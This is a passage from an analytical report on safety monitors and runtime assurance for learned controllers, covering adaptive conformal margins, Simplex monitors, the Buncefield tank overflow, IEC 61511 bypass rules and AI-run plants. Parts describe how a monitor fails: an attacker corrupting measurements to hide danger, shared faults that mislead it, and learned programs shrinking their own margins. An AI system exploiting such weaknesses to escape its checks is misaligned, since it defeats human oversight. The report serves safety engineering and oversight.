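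Gibbs and Candès proved that the average miss rate approaches the target however the conditions change. With the numbers above, the average after T steps is within 19/T of 10 percent. After 200 steps it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 19.5 percent, and after 1,900 steps it is within one percentage point of the target. The proof does not limit the chance of a miss on any particular step, such as one when a person walks in front of the robot.

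Adaptive conformal inference can also narrow the safety margin as well as widen it. It targets a miss rate of exactly 10 percent, rather than at most 10 percent, so if a robot never misses, the method narrows the margin until it does. The learning boiler controller imagined earlier similarly raised its own cut-off because there had been no accidents. Adaptive conformal inference has no reward to maximise, but it too loosens its limit after a period without misses.

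Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, where it is reasonable to care about averages. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, it kept the miss rate near the target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a version with a fixed allowance did not. They used a step size of 0.005, a tenth of the one in the example. A smaller step makes the margin steadier but slower to widen when conditions get worse.

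The method also needs feedback after each prediction on whether it was right. In *CoSMO* (2026), a navigation method for robots, an expert supplies the correct labels for what the robot has seen. Many machines have no such expert, and some of the experiments below use the program's own later estimate instead.

### Adaptive switching in simulation and on a robot arm

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the method to switching between an ordinary controller and a more cautious one. A learned program scores the safety of each action the ordinary controller proposes. If the score falls below a threshold, the cautious controller takes over. The threshold includes a margin that adapts to recent errors in the scores. A long run of accurate scores reduces the margin to zero, while repeated errors make it infinite,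 which forces a switch.

The test used a simulated car that has to reach a series of goals without touching obstacles. Each figure is an average over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No safety switch | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 40% target | 44.0 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 0.80 |

With the adaptive switch at its strictest setting, the car took a seventh as many unsafe steps as with the fixed switch but reached about 30 percent fewer goals. At the 40 percent setting, it took fewer unsafe steps with the adaptive switch and reached more goals. With either switch, however, the car reached fewer than half as many goals as it did without one, so the task was hard to do both safely and well.

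The count of unsafe steps is an imperfect measure of safety because it depends on the learned safety score. A step counted as unsafe when that score was too low, whether or not the car hit anything. The switch also depends on the score, so a wrong score can cause the same error in both the switch and the evaluation. The cautious controller is also learned and has not been proven safe. Huriot and colleagues therefore call their guarantee soft.

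The adaptive switch measures its error by comparing a safety score with an updated score one step later, but both scores come from the same learned model. In a simulation in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a car drove into a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The two scores kept agreeing for several steps, so the threshold did not adapt, and the car hit an obstacle.

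Cao and Bansal instead compare what the model predicted with what the cameras then show. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of possible outcomes their filter covers, and it scores each action by the worst outcome in that range. They tested the filter on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In 480 runs, they replayed recorded throws under four different filters and counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it did not interfere with.

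In familiar conditions, all the filters prevented a good number of failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out, Cao and Bansal's filter did well, as did one that treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe, but the filter that compared the model with itself prevented few failures. The filters differed most clearly when the model received images two-thirds of a second late, where Cao and Bansal's prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

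These results from real hardware are useful, but the mathematical guarantee behind them is weak. With the settings used on the arm, there is at least a 75 percent probability that the model's error will exceed the margin on no more than 45 percent of steps, plus a term that shrinks over time. This does not limit how often the tomato will fall. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The filter can break that assumption, because its interventions may produce movements that the calibration runs did not contain. Cao and Bansal state that the method has no formal safety guarantee.

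### Counting how bad a miss was

Adaptive conformal inference reacts the same way to a near miss and a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". In their version, a miss that also breaks a safety constraint counts as 1 + βc instead of 1, where c measures severity from 0 to 1 and β is a weight the designer chooses.

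With the earlier target of 10 percent, a step size of 0.05 and a β of 10, a miss that breaks no constraint still cuts the allowance by 0.045. A miss that breaks a constraint with a severity of 0.5 counts as 6 rather than 1 and cuts the allowance by 0.295. That is more than six times as much, so the margin widens much faster after a serious failure.

On one simulated benchmark with a 10 percent target, the system broke its constraints 5.98 percent of the time with the standard method and 1.53 percent with the new one. Task performance fell slightly. But the rule still adjusts to a severe failure only after it has happened, which is acceptable in a simulation but may not be in a chemical plant.

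The proofs also assume that some action meeting the safety condition is always available. Wu and colleagues suggest emergency braking or hovering. This assumption is reasonable for a slow robot, which can stop, but harder to justify for an airliner.

### Does adapting beat a good fixed margin?

An adaptive threshold can look better than it is when compared with a badly chosen fixed one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*. They simulated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. A filter corrected the controller's commands to maintain a gap of 3 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds. They varied the car's weight, the slope of the road and how strongly the car responded to commands, while the car ahead braked or drove in stop-and-go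 traffic. They counted an episode as safe only if the car kept the required gap throughout.

| Filter | Safe episodes out of 2,400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One standard model of the car, no added margin | 1,785 | 74.4% |
| Fixed conformal margin | 2,133 | 88.9% |
| Adaptive margin | 2,262 | 94.3% |
| Larger fixed margin | 2,287 | 95.3% |
| Worst case of eight models of the car | 2,375 | 99.0% |

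No filter allowed a collision. The adaptive margin was clearly safer than the fixed one from the same calibration data, and it beat a version of Gibbs and Candès's method by 5.21 percentage points. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues let their margin widen when predictions get worse but never let it fall below its calibrated starting value. The driving simulation described in the opening section had the same kind of one-way rule.

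But a larger fixed margin did slightly better, and planning for the worst case did better still. The worst-case filter also changed the controller's commands slightly less on average than the adaptive one, and its strongest jolts were milder. Its main disadvantage was that it took longer to compute. In a separate test on matched hardware, the adaptive filter needed 21 percent less time per step but was safe in 161 of 180 episodes, compared with 170 for the worst-case filter.

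The worst-case filter had an advantage it might not have on a real road, because its eight models included every combination of weight, slope and response in the main test. Adaptation should be most useful in conditions the models leave out, which this comparison did not cover. Still, when Zhou and colleagues tuned a fixed margin on one set of episodes and tested it on another, it was safe in 162 of 180 episodes and the adaptive margin in 158, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that adaptation has no universal advantage, and their results support that conclusion.

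### Letting the monitor use the learned program's output

A Simplex monitor is kept separate from the complicated controller to protect it from the controller's mistakes, but this can also leave the monitor with very little information about the situation. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) looked for information that the monitor could safely take from the learned program it supervises. Lui Sha, who pioneered the Simplex architecture, co-wrote the paper.

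In their example, a learned program drives a car while a simple monitor uses a laser scanner to look for obstacles the program has missed. The designers can use geometry to calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the monitor to detect it at a given distance, and from this they can work out a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the monitor has no information about lanes, so it may brake hard for a parked car in the next lane.

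In the new design, the monitor gets the lane markings from the learned program. The monitor still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only eases off the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away.

Bansal and colleagues let the monitor borrow another function's output only if that output and the function under supervision do not depend on each other. Lane detection qualifies because neither it nor obstacle detection uses the other's results. The monitor may not borrow from an earlier processing step that feeds obstacle detection, because one fault there could both hide the obstacle and mislead the monitor. The researchers also exclude later steps, such as route planning, because using them would create a loop that their proof does not cover.

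Each situation was simulated 10 times, with a fault that made the driving program miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in every run without a monitor and stopped in every run with either kind of monitor. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car never crashed, and it completed its route in 1 of 10 runs with the strictly separate monitor and 7 of 10 with the monitor that knew about lanes.

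Bansal and colleagues also tried sending information the other way. The monitor alerts the learned planner to the obstacle, instead of braking at once, so the planner can look for another route. The monitor checks the new plan before the car follows it. In a different simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. The researchers have not yet tested both directions together in one car.

The gain in the neighbouring lane depends on correct lane detection, working sensors, and obstacles that stand still or move away. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous in any case, since it may drift into oncoming traffic. This is true, but the new design adds another way for the same fault to cause harm. If the program places the lane a metre too far to the left, the monitor may classify an obstacle straight ahead as being in the next lane and not brake for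 it.

Their own analysis shows that the new monitor can be less effective than a strictly separate one when lane and obstacle detection both fail. For example, the lane fault might have a 20 percent chance of causing unsafe driving by itself and a 40 percent chance of misleading the monitor, and the missed obstacle might have a 50 percent chance of causing unsafe driving if the monitor does not act. The overall chance of unsafe driving would then be 20 percent with a strictly separate monitor, 36 percent with the new one and 60 percent with none.

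How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. In the test, a single learned model produced both outputs from the same cameras and laser scanner. Glare or fog could degrade both outputs at once, which would be a common-cause failure. The definition of independence does not rule this out, because it covers only whether one function depends on the other, not whether they share a source. The experiment did not test for such a failure, because the researchers created the fault by replaying driving commands from an empty road, which left lane detection unaffected.

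Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They would use large learned models as assistants, with a verified controller as a backup, and independently check the models' outputs wherever engineers can specify what a correct output is. By that standard, a monitor that gets lane markings from another source should have some way of checking them.

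### When the monitor's measurements are false

Everything so far assumes that the monitor can trust its measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines a mobile phone network run by a learned program, where many measurements come from phones that an attacker might control. It asks how many measurements can be false before no monitor can tell whether the network is safe.

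Suppose the temperature limit is 100 °C and an attacker controls two of four thermometers. If two read 90 and two read 110, no computation can determine which pair is correct. Adding a fifth thermometer that the attacker doesn't control puts the correct readings in the majority. Tolerating two false readings therefore takes five thermometers, and tolerating one takes three. The Lufthansa aircraft had three sensors, enough to tolerate one false reading, but two of them froze.

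Al-Eryani extends this reasoning to measurements of different quantities that are related by a model of the system. The monitor needs only enough uncorrupted measurements to work out the quantity that determines whether the system is safe, rather than the system's full state. In the network he studied, a monitor could tolerate three corrupted measurements if it only had to judge the total load, but only one if it had to know the full state.

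With fewer measurements than required, an attacker can make a safe situation and a dangerous one look identical. Every monitor must then either interrupt some safe operation or miss some danger, even with more computing power or a better detector. Adding a few measurements that the attacker cannot reach reduces the problem. Three trusted counters inside the network's own equipment raised the number of corrupted measurements that the monitor could tolerate from two to six, because those counters alone were enough to distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones.

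The full result holds only for measurements without noise. With noise, the attack still works, but even a monitor with enough good measurements will sometimes be wrong. The problem is worse for a self-adjusting margin, because false readings that match the program's predictions can both hide a danger and make conditions look calm, which leads the program to reduce its margin.

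## The Buncefield tank overflow and separate shutdown systems in process plants

A petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, had an independent monitor with its own sensor. When the tank's level gauge stuck on 11 December 2005, the monitor failed to respond because a test lever had left it disabled. The chemical and fuel industries have detailed rules for keeping shutdown systems separate from control, calculating how often they will fail, and switching them off on purpose.

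### The night of the overflow

Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres, began receiving unleaded petrol from a pipeline at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major industrial hazards, gives the timeline. At 03:05 on Sunday the level shown in the control room stopped rising, although the petrol kept rising. The gauge's three high-level alarms all used the same reading, so none sounded.

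A separate high-level switch near the top of the tank should have sounded another alarm and closed the pipeline valves, but it did not respond either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. In the still air, a white vapour cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by saw it and alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then.

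The explosion injured 43 people, none of them seriously, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident* (2008). Fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. About 16,500 people worked on the industrial estate next door, but nobody died, partly because the explosion happened early on a Sunday.

The supervisors had two and a half hours to notice that the gauge had stuck, but little to alert them. They relied on alarms to know when a tank was nearly full, so when none sounded they had no reason to check. Their one screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was behind several others. They could not see the flow rate in this pipeline, which another site controlled, and did not know that the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

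They also lacked a reliable way to stop the flow. The screen had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it to the valves, and several supervisors did not know this. Apart from the high-level switch, the only ways to stop this pipeline in an emergency were to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring company's site.

### The gauge and the padlock

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and at other times called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody established why it kept sticking, and the depot's operations manager did not know how often it happened.

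Software could have detected the fault by comparing the gauge reading with the expected delivery. The COMAH Competent Authority says later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm in such a case. A paper hosted by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the installed system could already compare intended and actual fuel movements, but that nobody appears to have set this function up correctly for Tank 912.

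The high-level switch failed for a different reason. It had a lever with three positions, and it worked normally when the lever was horizontal. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, so that a technician could test the alarm. Lowering it was useful only on switches that detected a *low* level, and disabled a high-level switch like this one.

The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, intended a padlock to hold the lever horizontal, but did not make its importance clear. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and installed the switch without it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the lowered position after a test or fall into it, so a test meant to reveal hidden failures could cause one. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

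The gauge and the switch had separate sensors and failed separately, so this was not a common-cause failure in the hardware. But the same contractor looked after both, and the same managers did not follow up the faults in either. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that each device's unreliability increased the depot's dependence on the other.

Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response*, a page by HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator. Motherwell's fine was £1,000.

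### Layers of protection

Engineers give a process plant several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead directly to an accident.

| Layer | Job | At Tank 912 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Keeps the process in its normal range | Gauge and supervisors |
| Alarm | Tells a person to act | Three alarms on the gauge |
| Safety instrumented system | Shuts the process down automatically | High-level switch and pipeline valves |
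| Relief and containment | Releases excess pressure or catches a spill | Roof vents and the wall around the tank |

A safety instrumented system includes the sensor, the device that triggers an automatic shutdown when needed, and the valve or motor that carries it out. On a pressurised vessel, the last layer often includes a relief valve like the boiler's, which needs no electronics. At Buncefield, the vents let the petrol out, and the wall around the tank leaked at its joints and where pipes passed through it. Fuel and firefighting chemicals reached the groundwater.

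Protection layers that share a component can fail together. Tank 912's control and alarm layers did so because both depended on one gauge. The Board was also concerned that an operator could be a shared component, since distracting someone who both controls the filling and must respond to the final alarm can defeat both layers. It therefore recommended that petrol depots fit automatic overfill protection, physically and electrically separate from the gauge. It also wanted the depot receiving the fuel to be able to stop a delivery on its own.

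### What IEC 61511 asks

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, a version for process plants. It first published IEC 61511 in 2003 and substantially revised it in 2016. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the main part of the 2003 edition.

IEC 61511 begins with a study of what could go wrong and how much protection each hazard needs. It expresses that protection as a safety integrity level (SIL), which for a rarely used shutdown is a range of failure probabilities. When needed, a SIL 1 function fails between one time in 10 and one in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. According to the Board, most British chemical plants specify SIL 1 or 2.

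The first edition of the standard does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system reduces a risk by a factor of ten or more, unless that system itself meets the standard. A fault in the control system may also start the emergency.

The standard does not require complete separation between control and shutdown systems. If a company does not build its control system to the safety standard, it must keep that system separate enough that it cannot compromise the shutdown system. The two systems may exchange information and even share a sensor or valve. But if a failure of the shared device could both cause an emergency and prevent the shutdown, the company must first show that the overall risk is acceptable. The Wisconsin boiler code is stricter, requiring a separate sensor in every case.

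*Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide by an industry group called the 61508 Association, describes four ways to arrange control and shutdown systems. In the oldest, the two have no connection. In the next, a simple data link joins them. "Integrated" systems keep separate processors but share a network and sometimes an engineer's workstation. "Common" systems run both functions in the same controller, sometimes on the same processor. The Association found that integrated systems were becoming more widespread but "common" ones were still rare.

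Separation has practical benefits besides preventing shared faults. Engineers change control software far more often than shutdown software, and they are less likely to disturb the shutdown function by accident if the systems are separate. Separation also gives inspectors less to analyse. The Association adds that integrating the systems increases security risks, and attackers have already targeted a shutdown system.

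The industry has nevertheless continued to combine systems. The first edition of IEC 61511 mainly assumed that safety functions were independent, but IEC's *Functional safety* (2020) explains that the second edition had to address a trend towards several safety functions sharing automation systems.

The standard leaves little room for self-set limits. Designers must specify each trip point, the value at which a shutdown begins, and any modification needs prior analysis and authorisation. The first edition also forbids artificial intelligence in certain controllers that companies choose for SIL 2 shutdowns because the controllers performed well in earlier use.

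It does allow a limit to change in some batch plants, which make different products in the same equipment. The shutdown system may use a different trip point for each recipe, which the operator may select through the ordinary control system. The plant must then confirm that the shutdown system received the right selection, and a wrong message from the control system must not compromise safety. The control system can therefore choose only from a list of approved limits.

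People may always use a shutdown system to stop the plant. Unless the specification says otherwise, there must be a manual control, such as a stop button, that works even if the shutdown system's computer has failed. The button at Buncefield would not have met this requirement because it was not connected. The standard normally requires a reset after a trip, as North Carolina does for boilers.

### The probability that a shutdown will fail

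A shutdown system may sit idle for years. If its valve seizes during that time, nobody may know until a test reveals it or an emergency occurs. IEC 61511 requires companies to calculate the probability of failure and leaves the choice of method to the analyst. A common approximation for a single channel, meaning one complete chain from sensor to valve, is

probability of failure = λT/2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected between tests and T is the time between tests. Suppose there are 2 such failures per million hours and the company tests the channel once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The chance of a failure during the year is about 0.0175. On average a failure happens halfway through the year and stays hidden for the other half, so the probability that the channel is out of action at any given moment is about 0.0088. This is equivalent to 77 hours a year without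 protection, and it falls within SIL 2.

The company might add a second channel, so that either one can stop the process. If the two never fail for the same reason, the probability that both are out of action is

(λT)²/3

or about 0.0001. Simply squaring 0.0088 gives a slightly lower figure, but that is too optimistic. If technicians test both channels on the same day, both are most likely to have failed by the end of the year, when the next test is almost due.

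Real channels do share some causes of failure. The same sludge might clog both sensors, or the same technician might set both incorrectly. Engineers call the shared fraction of failures β, and the formula becomes

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

If β is 10 percent, the first term is about 0.00008 and the second about 0.00088. The total is close to 0.001, nearly ten times the figure without shared failures. Shared failures account for more than 90 percent of that total.

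| Arrangement | No shared failures | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| Two channels, either can trip | 0.0001 | 0.00096 |
| Three channels, any can trip | 0.000001 | 0.00088 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |

A third channel of the same kind therefore adds almost nothing. Reducing the shared fraction from 10 to 5 percent would do more, bringing the two-channel figure down to about 0.0005. To prevent shared failures, HSE recommends different technologies, such as relief valves, physical separation, and independent utilities, maintenance and testing.

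The last row of the table shows why many plants use voting. Requiring two channels to agree raises the failure probability only slightly and prevents a single faulty sensor from shutting down the plant.

Better fault detection can reduce the probability of failure as much as adding a second channel. The Board encouraged depots to replace simple level switches with sensors that continuously check themselves. If these checks immediately revealed 90 percent of the failures in a single channel and the company acted on them at once, the failure probability would drop to about 0.0009, roughly the same as for two ordinary channels.

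These figures are uncertain. The value of β is usually an estimate, because both channels rarely fail together. The formula also assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and leaves the equipment working. The Board noted that technicians could test the usual roof-mounted switch fully only by filling the tank to the danger level, which companies were reluctant to do. If technicians leave a switch disabled after one yearly test in 100, as they could at Buncefield by forgetting a lever, they add 0.01 to its failure probability, which is more than all the hardware failures add in the single-channel example.

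The risk also depends on how often the plant needs the shutdown. Suppose one gauge failure in 50 would cause an overflow if there were no automatic shutdown. If the gauge stuck once a year, a tank with the single channel would overflow about once in 5,700 years. If it stuck once a week, as at Buncefield, the tank would overflow about once in 110 years, even with a working switch.

### Why plants bypass their own protections

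In *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a paper for the equipment maker Schneider Electric, Elliott lists start-up, process changes, testing, repair and the replacement of faulty instruments among the reasons for a bypass. Some processes could not start without one. For example, a pump that shuts down whenever the flow is too low cannot start from rest unless a bypass suspends that trip for a few seconds.

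Testing is the best reason for allowing bypasses. If a plant stopped for maintenance only once every five years and technicians could test the single channel only then, the channel's failure probability would be about 0.044. Testing it yearly while the plant runs would keep that probability at 0.0088, and an eight-hour bypass for each test would add only 0.0009. IEC 61511 requires facilities for testing during operation if planned shutdowns are too far apart.

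False trips are a harder case because a failing sensor may repeatedly shut down a plant that is running normally. Each restart takes the process through unusual conditions, and false trips, like the nuisance activations that worried the F-16's designers, can make operators distrust the system. But a bypass removes the protection along with the false trips, and someone must correctly judge that the sensor is faulty.

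Long bypasses substantially increase risk. Bypassing a single channel for 88 hours a year puts it out of action for another 1 percent of the time. This adds 0.01 to the original failure probability of 0.0088, more than doubling it to about 0.019, so the channel no longer meets SIL 2. The calculation assumes that nobody compensates for the bypass. Unlike a hidden fault, a bypass is known to the staff, who can reduce the flow or post someone to watch the tank.

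With two channels, the effect of a bypass depends on whether it disables one or both. Bypassing one channel for 88 hours adds less than 0.0001 to the pair's probability of failure, because the other still works. If a single switch disables both for the same time, it adds 0.01, which makes the pair about 11 times as likely to fail and removes nearly all the benefit of having a second channel.

### Permission, time limits and logs

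Elliott reproduces the 2016 edition's main rules on bypasses. A plant may keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know what to do before, during and after the bypass, and how long it may last. Locks or passwords, backed by management controls, must prevent unauthorised use. The standard also suggests that companies consider automatic time limits and a cap on how many bypasses are active at once.

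Another clause, which the trade site Instrumentation Tools quotes, requires every bypass to be authorised and visibly indicated, and its status logged. The standard does not specify which employee must authorise a bypass. Its first edition leaves the assignment of responsibilities to each plant's safety planning and to national law. A sensible company would not leave the decision to a supervisor under pressure to keep production going.

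The substitute protection can be hard to provide. When a company repairs a faulty shutdown function that has no backup, the first edition requires the temporary measures to reduce risk at least as much as the working function did. The single channel in the example reduces risk by a factor of about 114. A person watching the ordinary gauge would not be enough, because the standard limits the risk reduction claimed for the entire control system to a factor of less than ten.

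### How protections stay off

Buncefield is the best-documented case of this going wrong. The lowered lever had the same effect as a bypass, but with no permission, time limit, alarm or log entry. In other cases, staff did know that a switch was not working. They had found the fault in Tank 912's previous switch by the first week of April 2004, but the tank stayed in use and a new switch was not in place until 1 July, nearly three months later, compared with the 88 hours in the example. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, ran for at least nine months without a working switch.

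Alarms became less effective in a similar way. Each of the eight supervisors used them differently. When storage space was short, they sometimes let the petrol rise past the "high" alarm and occasionally past the "high-high" one. Written procedures did not say whether this was ever acceptable. Everyone in the control room could also change the alarm settings, although the investigators found no sign that this contributed to the accident. The Board later asked the industry to develop systems that control and log overrides.

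Elliott describes weaknesses in several common methods of bypassing. With a key switch, someone can bypass the wrong instrument, and there may be no record of who did it. On a control-room computer, operators can miss important alarms among the many screens. Engineers' programming tools may not record when a bypass began or ended. These problems are plausible, but Elliott gives no figures for how often they occur, and his employer sells software meant to solve them.

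That software records each bypass and reminds the next shift about it. It can also stop an operator from *removing* a bypass while the reading is at a level that would trip the plant. This avoids a needless shutdown if the sensor is faulty, but if the reading is correct, it keeps the protection off when the plant needs it.

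## Learning controllers in chemical plants and data centres

Engineers fix a plant's trip points in advance but have more freedom in how they run the process below them. Some companies now let learning programs do part of this work. The programs described here learned to run valves, chillers and fans with less energy, while people kept control of the limits. In one trial, people also loosened limits that were restricting the program.

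### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. One at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Fluctuations in the column's liquid level can reduce the quality of the butadiene. The column can run partly on waste heat, and using more waste heat reduces the amount of steam it needs.

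Operators adjusted two valves by hand because the plant's automatic control methods could not keep up when rain or snow suddenly changed the air temperature. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022, when ENEOS Materials took over the business.

The control-equipment maker Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) developed a reinforcement-learning program called FKDPP in 2018. Such a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, a score that its designers define. Yokogawa (2022) describes how the companies prepared it for the column. The program first practised on a simulator that engineers built from the plant's design data, where mistakes did no harm. Engineers then tested it against live data and past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. They checked that control was stable, that the product met its specification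 and that veteran operators were satisfied with the program's instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators also entered the program's valve settings by hand before it controlled the valves directly.

The program then controlled the valves for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reports that the product was good enough to ship and that people essentially only had to monitor. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the program. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the program used 40 percent less steam to maintain the liquid level than operators had, and describes it as a routine part of operations.

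Yokogawa's accounts of the shutdown are hard to reconcile. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa called the program robust because the same model could stay in use after engineers had modified the plant. It later described a new version of the model, revised with plant data, that began running in April 2022 after the shutdown. If the companies changed the model and the plant at about the same time, the following year of stable operation is weak evidence that the same model can control a modified plant.

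### What stayed outside the program's reach

The program controlled the valves, but the plant kept its existing safety functions, including interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. The ordinary control system carried out the program's commands and worked alongside separate emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. JSR evaluated the safety of the arrangement, and the companies planned what to do if the program malfunctioned.

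Yokogawa describes these protections only in general terms, so outsiders cannot judge how much safety margin they left. It does say that the program's working range is within 5 percent of the target liquid level, which staff hope to narrow to about 2 percent. This range measures how well the program controls the column and is not a trip point.

Staff could also stop the program and return to normal operation, but an operator then had to adjust the two valves by hand because conventional automation had never managed them. Yokogawa lists relieving experienced operators of this round-the-clock work as a benefit, and ENEOS Materials cites the retirement of such operators as a problem for the industry. If Bainbridge is right that skills fade without use, this fallback will get worse unless operators keep practising.

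During the 35 days, operators telephoned a member of staff several times to ask whether they could stop the program. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could see that an action was unfamiliar, but it was much harder to tell whether it was wrong. There may be time to call before using the override when a liquid level drifts slowly, but a faster failure would leave the plant dependent on its automatic shutdown.

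### Google's cooling controller

Data centres use a lot of electricity to keep their servers cool. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Google began with a program that recommended changes to the cooling, and managers decided whether to follow them. The cooling systems used around 40 percent less energy, but carrying out the recommendations took operators too much effort, so in 2018 Google let a program control the cooling directly at several sites.

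Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe what it does every five minutes:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards actions in which it has low confidence and actions that would break safety constraints written by the operators.
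4. It chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it from the cloud to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks the action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

The local check is the closest thing here to an independent monitor. It uses its own list of constraints, so a mistake in the cloud program's list won't necessarily affect it. But if both checks depend on the same faulty thermometer, a dangerous action could pass both.

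If the program violates a safety constraint, the system automatically and smoothly switches to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and control then passes to the site's conventional rules. This fallback is stronger than the one at Yokkaichi because those rules can run the cooling without a person adjusting every valve.

Gamble and Gao report that the sites were at first 12 percent more efficient than before, and about 30 percent more efficient after nine months. Google had kept the program within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured.

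People decide whether to widen the range, but the program's good record is likely to influence them. A short record is poor evidence about rare failures. Nine months without a failure at one site would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as four failures a year. Knowing how the cooling system behaves outside the current range would be a better reason to widen it.

Outsiders know little about how the controller works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. However, researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later described a reinforcement-learning program that they said used a similar core algorithm. Their paper explains much more clearly how such a program handles its limits.

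### Changing a setpoint and changing a limit

A setpoint is a controller's target, not a limit. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested their program on the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. They worked with Trane, a supplier of building control systems.

At one site, the program could choose a water temperature between 40 and 52 °F for each chiller. It could move a setpoint within that range, for example from 44 to 46 °F, but only people could change a limit, such as by raising the top of the range from 52 to 54 °F.

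Every five minutes, the program evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, subject to 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings that would follow. The constraints on settings are easy to enforce because the program never sends a forbidden setting. Enforcing those on sensor readings depends on a prediction, which may be wrong.

To allow for errors, ten neural networks each made a prediction. For an upper limit, the program accepted a combination only if

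average prediction + α × standard deviation ≤ limit

The standard deviation measures how much the ten predictions differ, and the researchers set α to 1. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6 °F. A standard deviation of 0.3 gives a sum of 44.9, so the program may go ahead, but 0.6 gives 45.2, so it must choose something else.

The program therefore set its own safety margin inside a limit that people had set. It could not raise the limit, but it could make the margin too small. All ten networks learned from the same data, so they could all give nearly the same wrong answer, and their close agreement would make the margin smallest when a large one was most needed.

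The researchers also retrained the program every day while it was in use. In about one decision in 20, the program tried a promising action whose predicted effects were less certain. With a decision every five minutes, it ran about 14 of these experiments in a full day. They were useful because the conventional rules had nearly always led to the same actions, so the old data showed little about the alternatives. Each experiment still had to pass the constraint checks.

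### A setpoint that compensated for a sensor

At times the water supplied to the building had an upper limit of 45 °F, measured by a main sensor. One chiller controlled its temperature with a different sensor, which read 2 degrees higher. When the chiller was set to 45 °F, the main sensor read 43 °F, which was colder than necessary. The program learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to 45 °F.

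Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement. The program changed only a setpoint, and the measured supply temperature stayed within its limit. But their judgement assumes the main sensor was correct. If it was reading 2 degrees too low, the water was actually at 47 °F, and neither the program nor the constraint could have detected the error.

A separate cap of 45 °F on the chiller's setpoint would have prevented that error, but it would have wasted energy whenever the main sensor was right. In an office or a block of flats, slightly warm water mostly affects comfort, so the energy saved by omitting the cap may be worth the risk. The cap would be more attractive in a chemical reactor.

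### How people came to relax the limits

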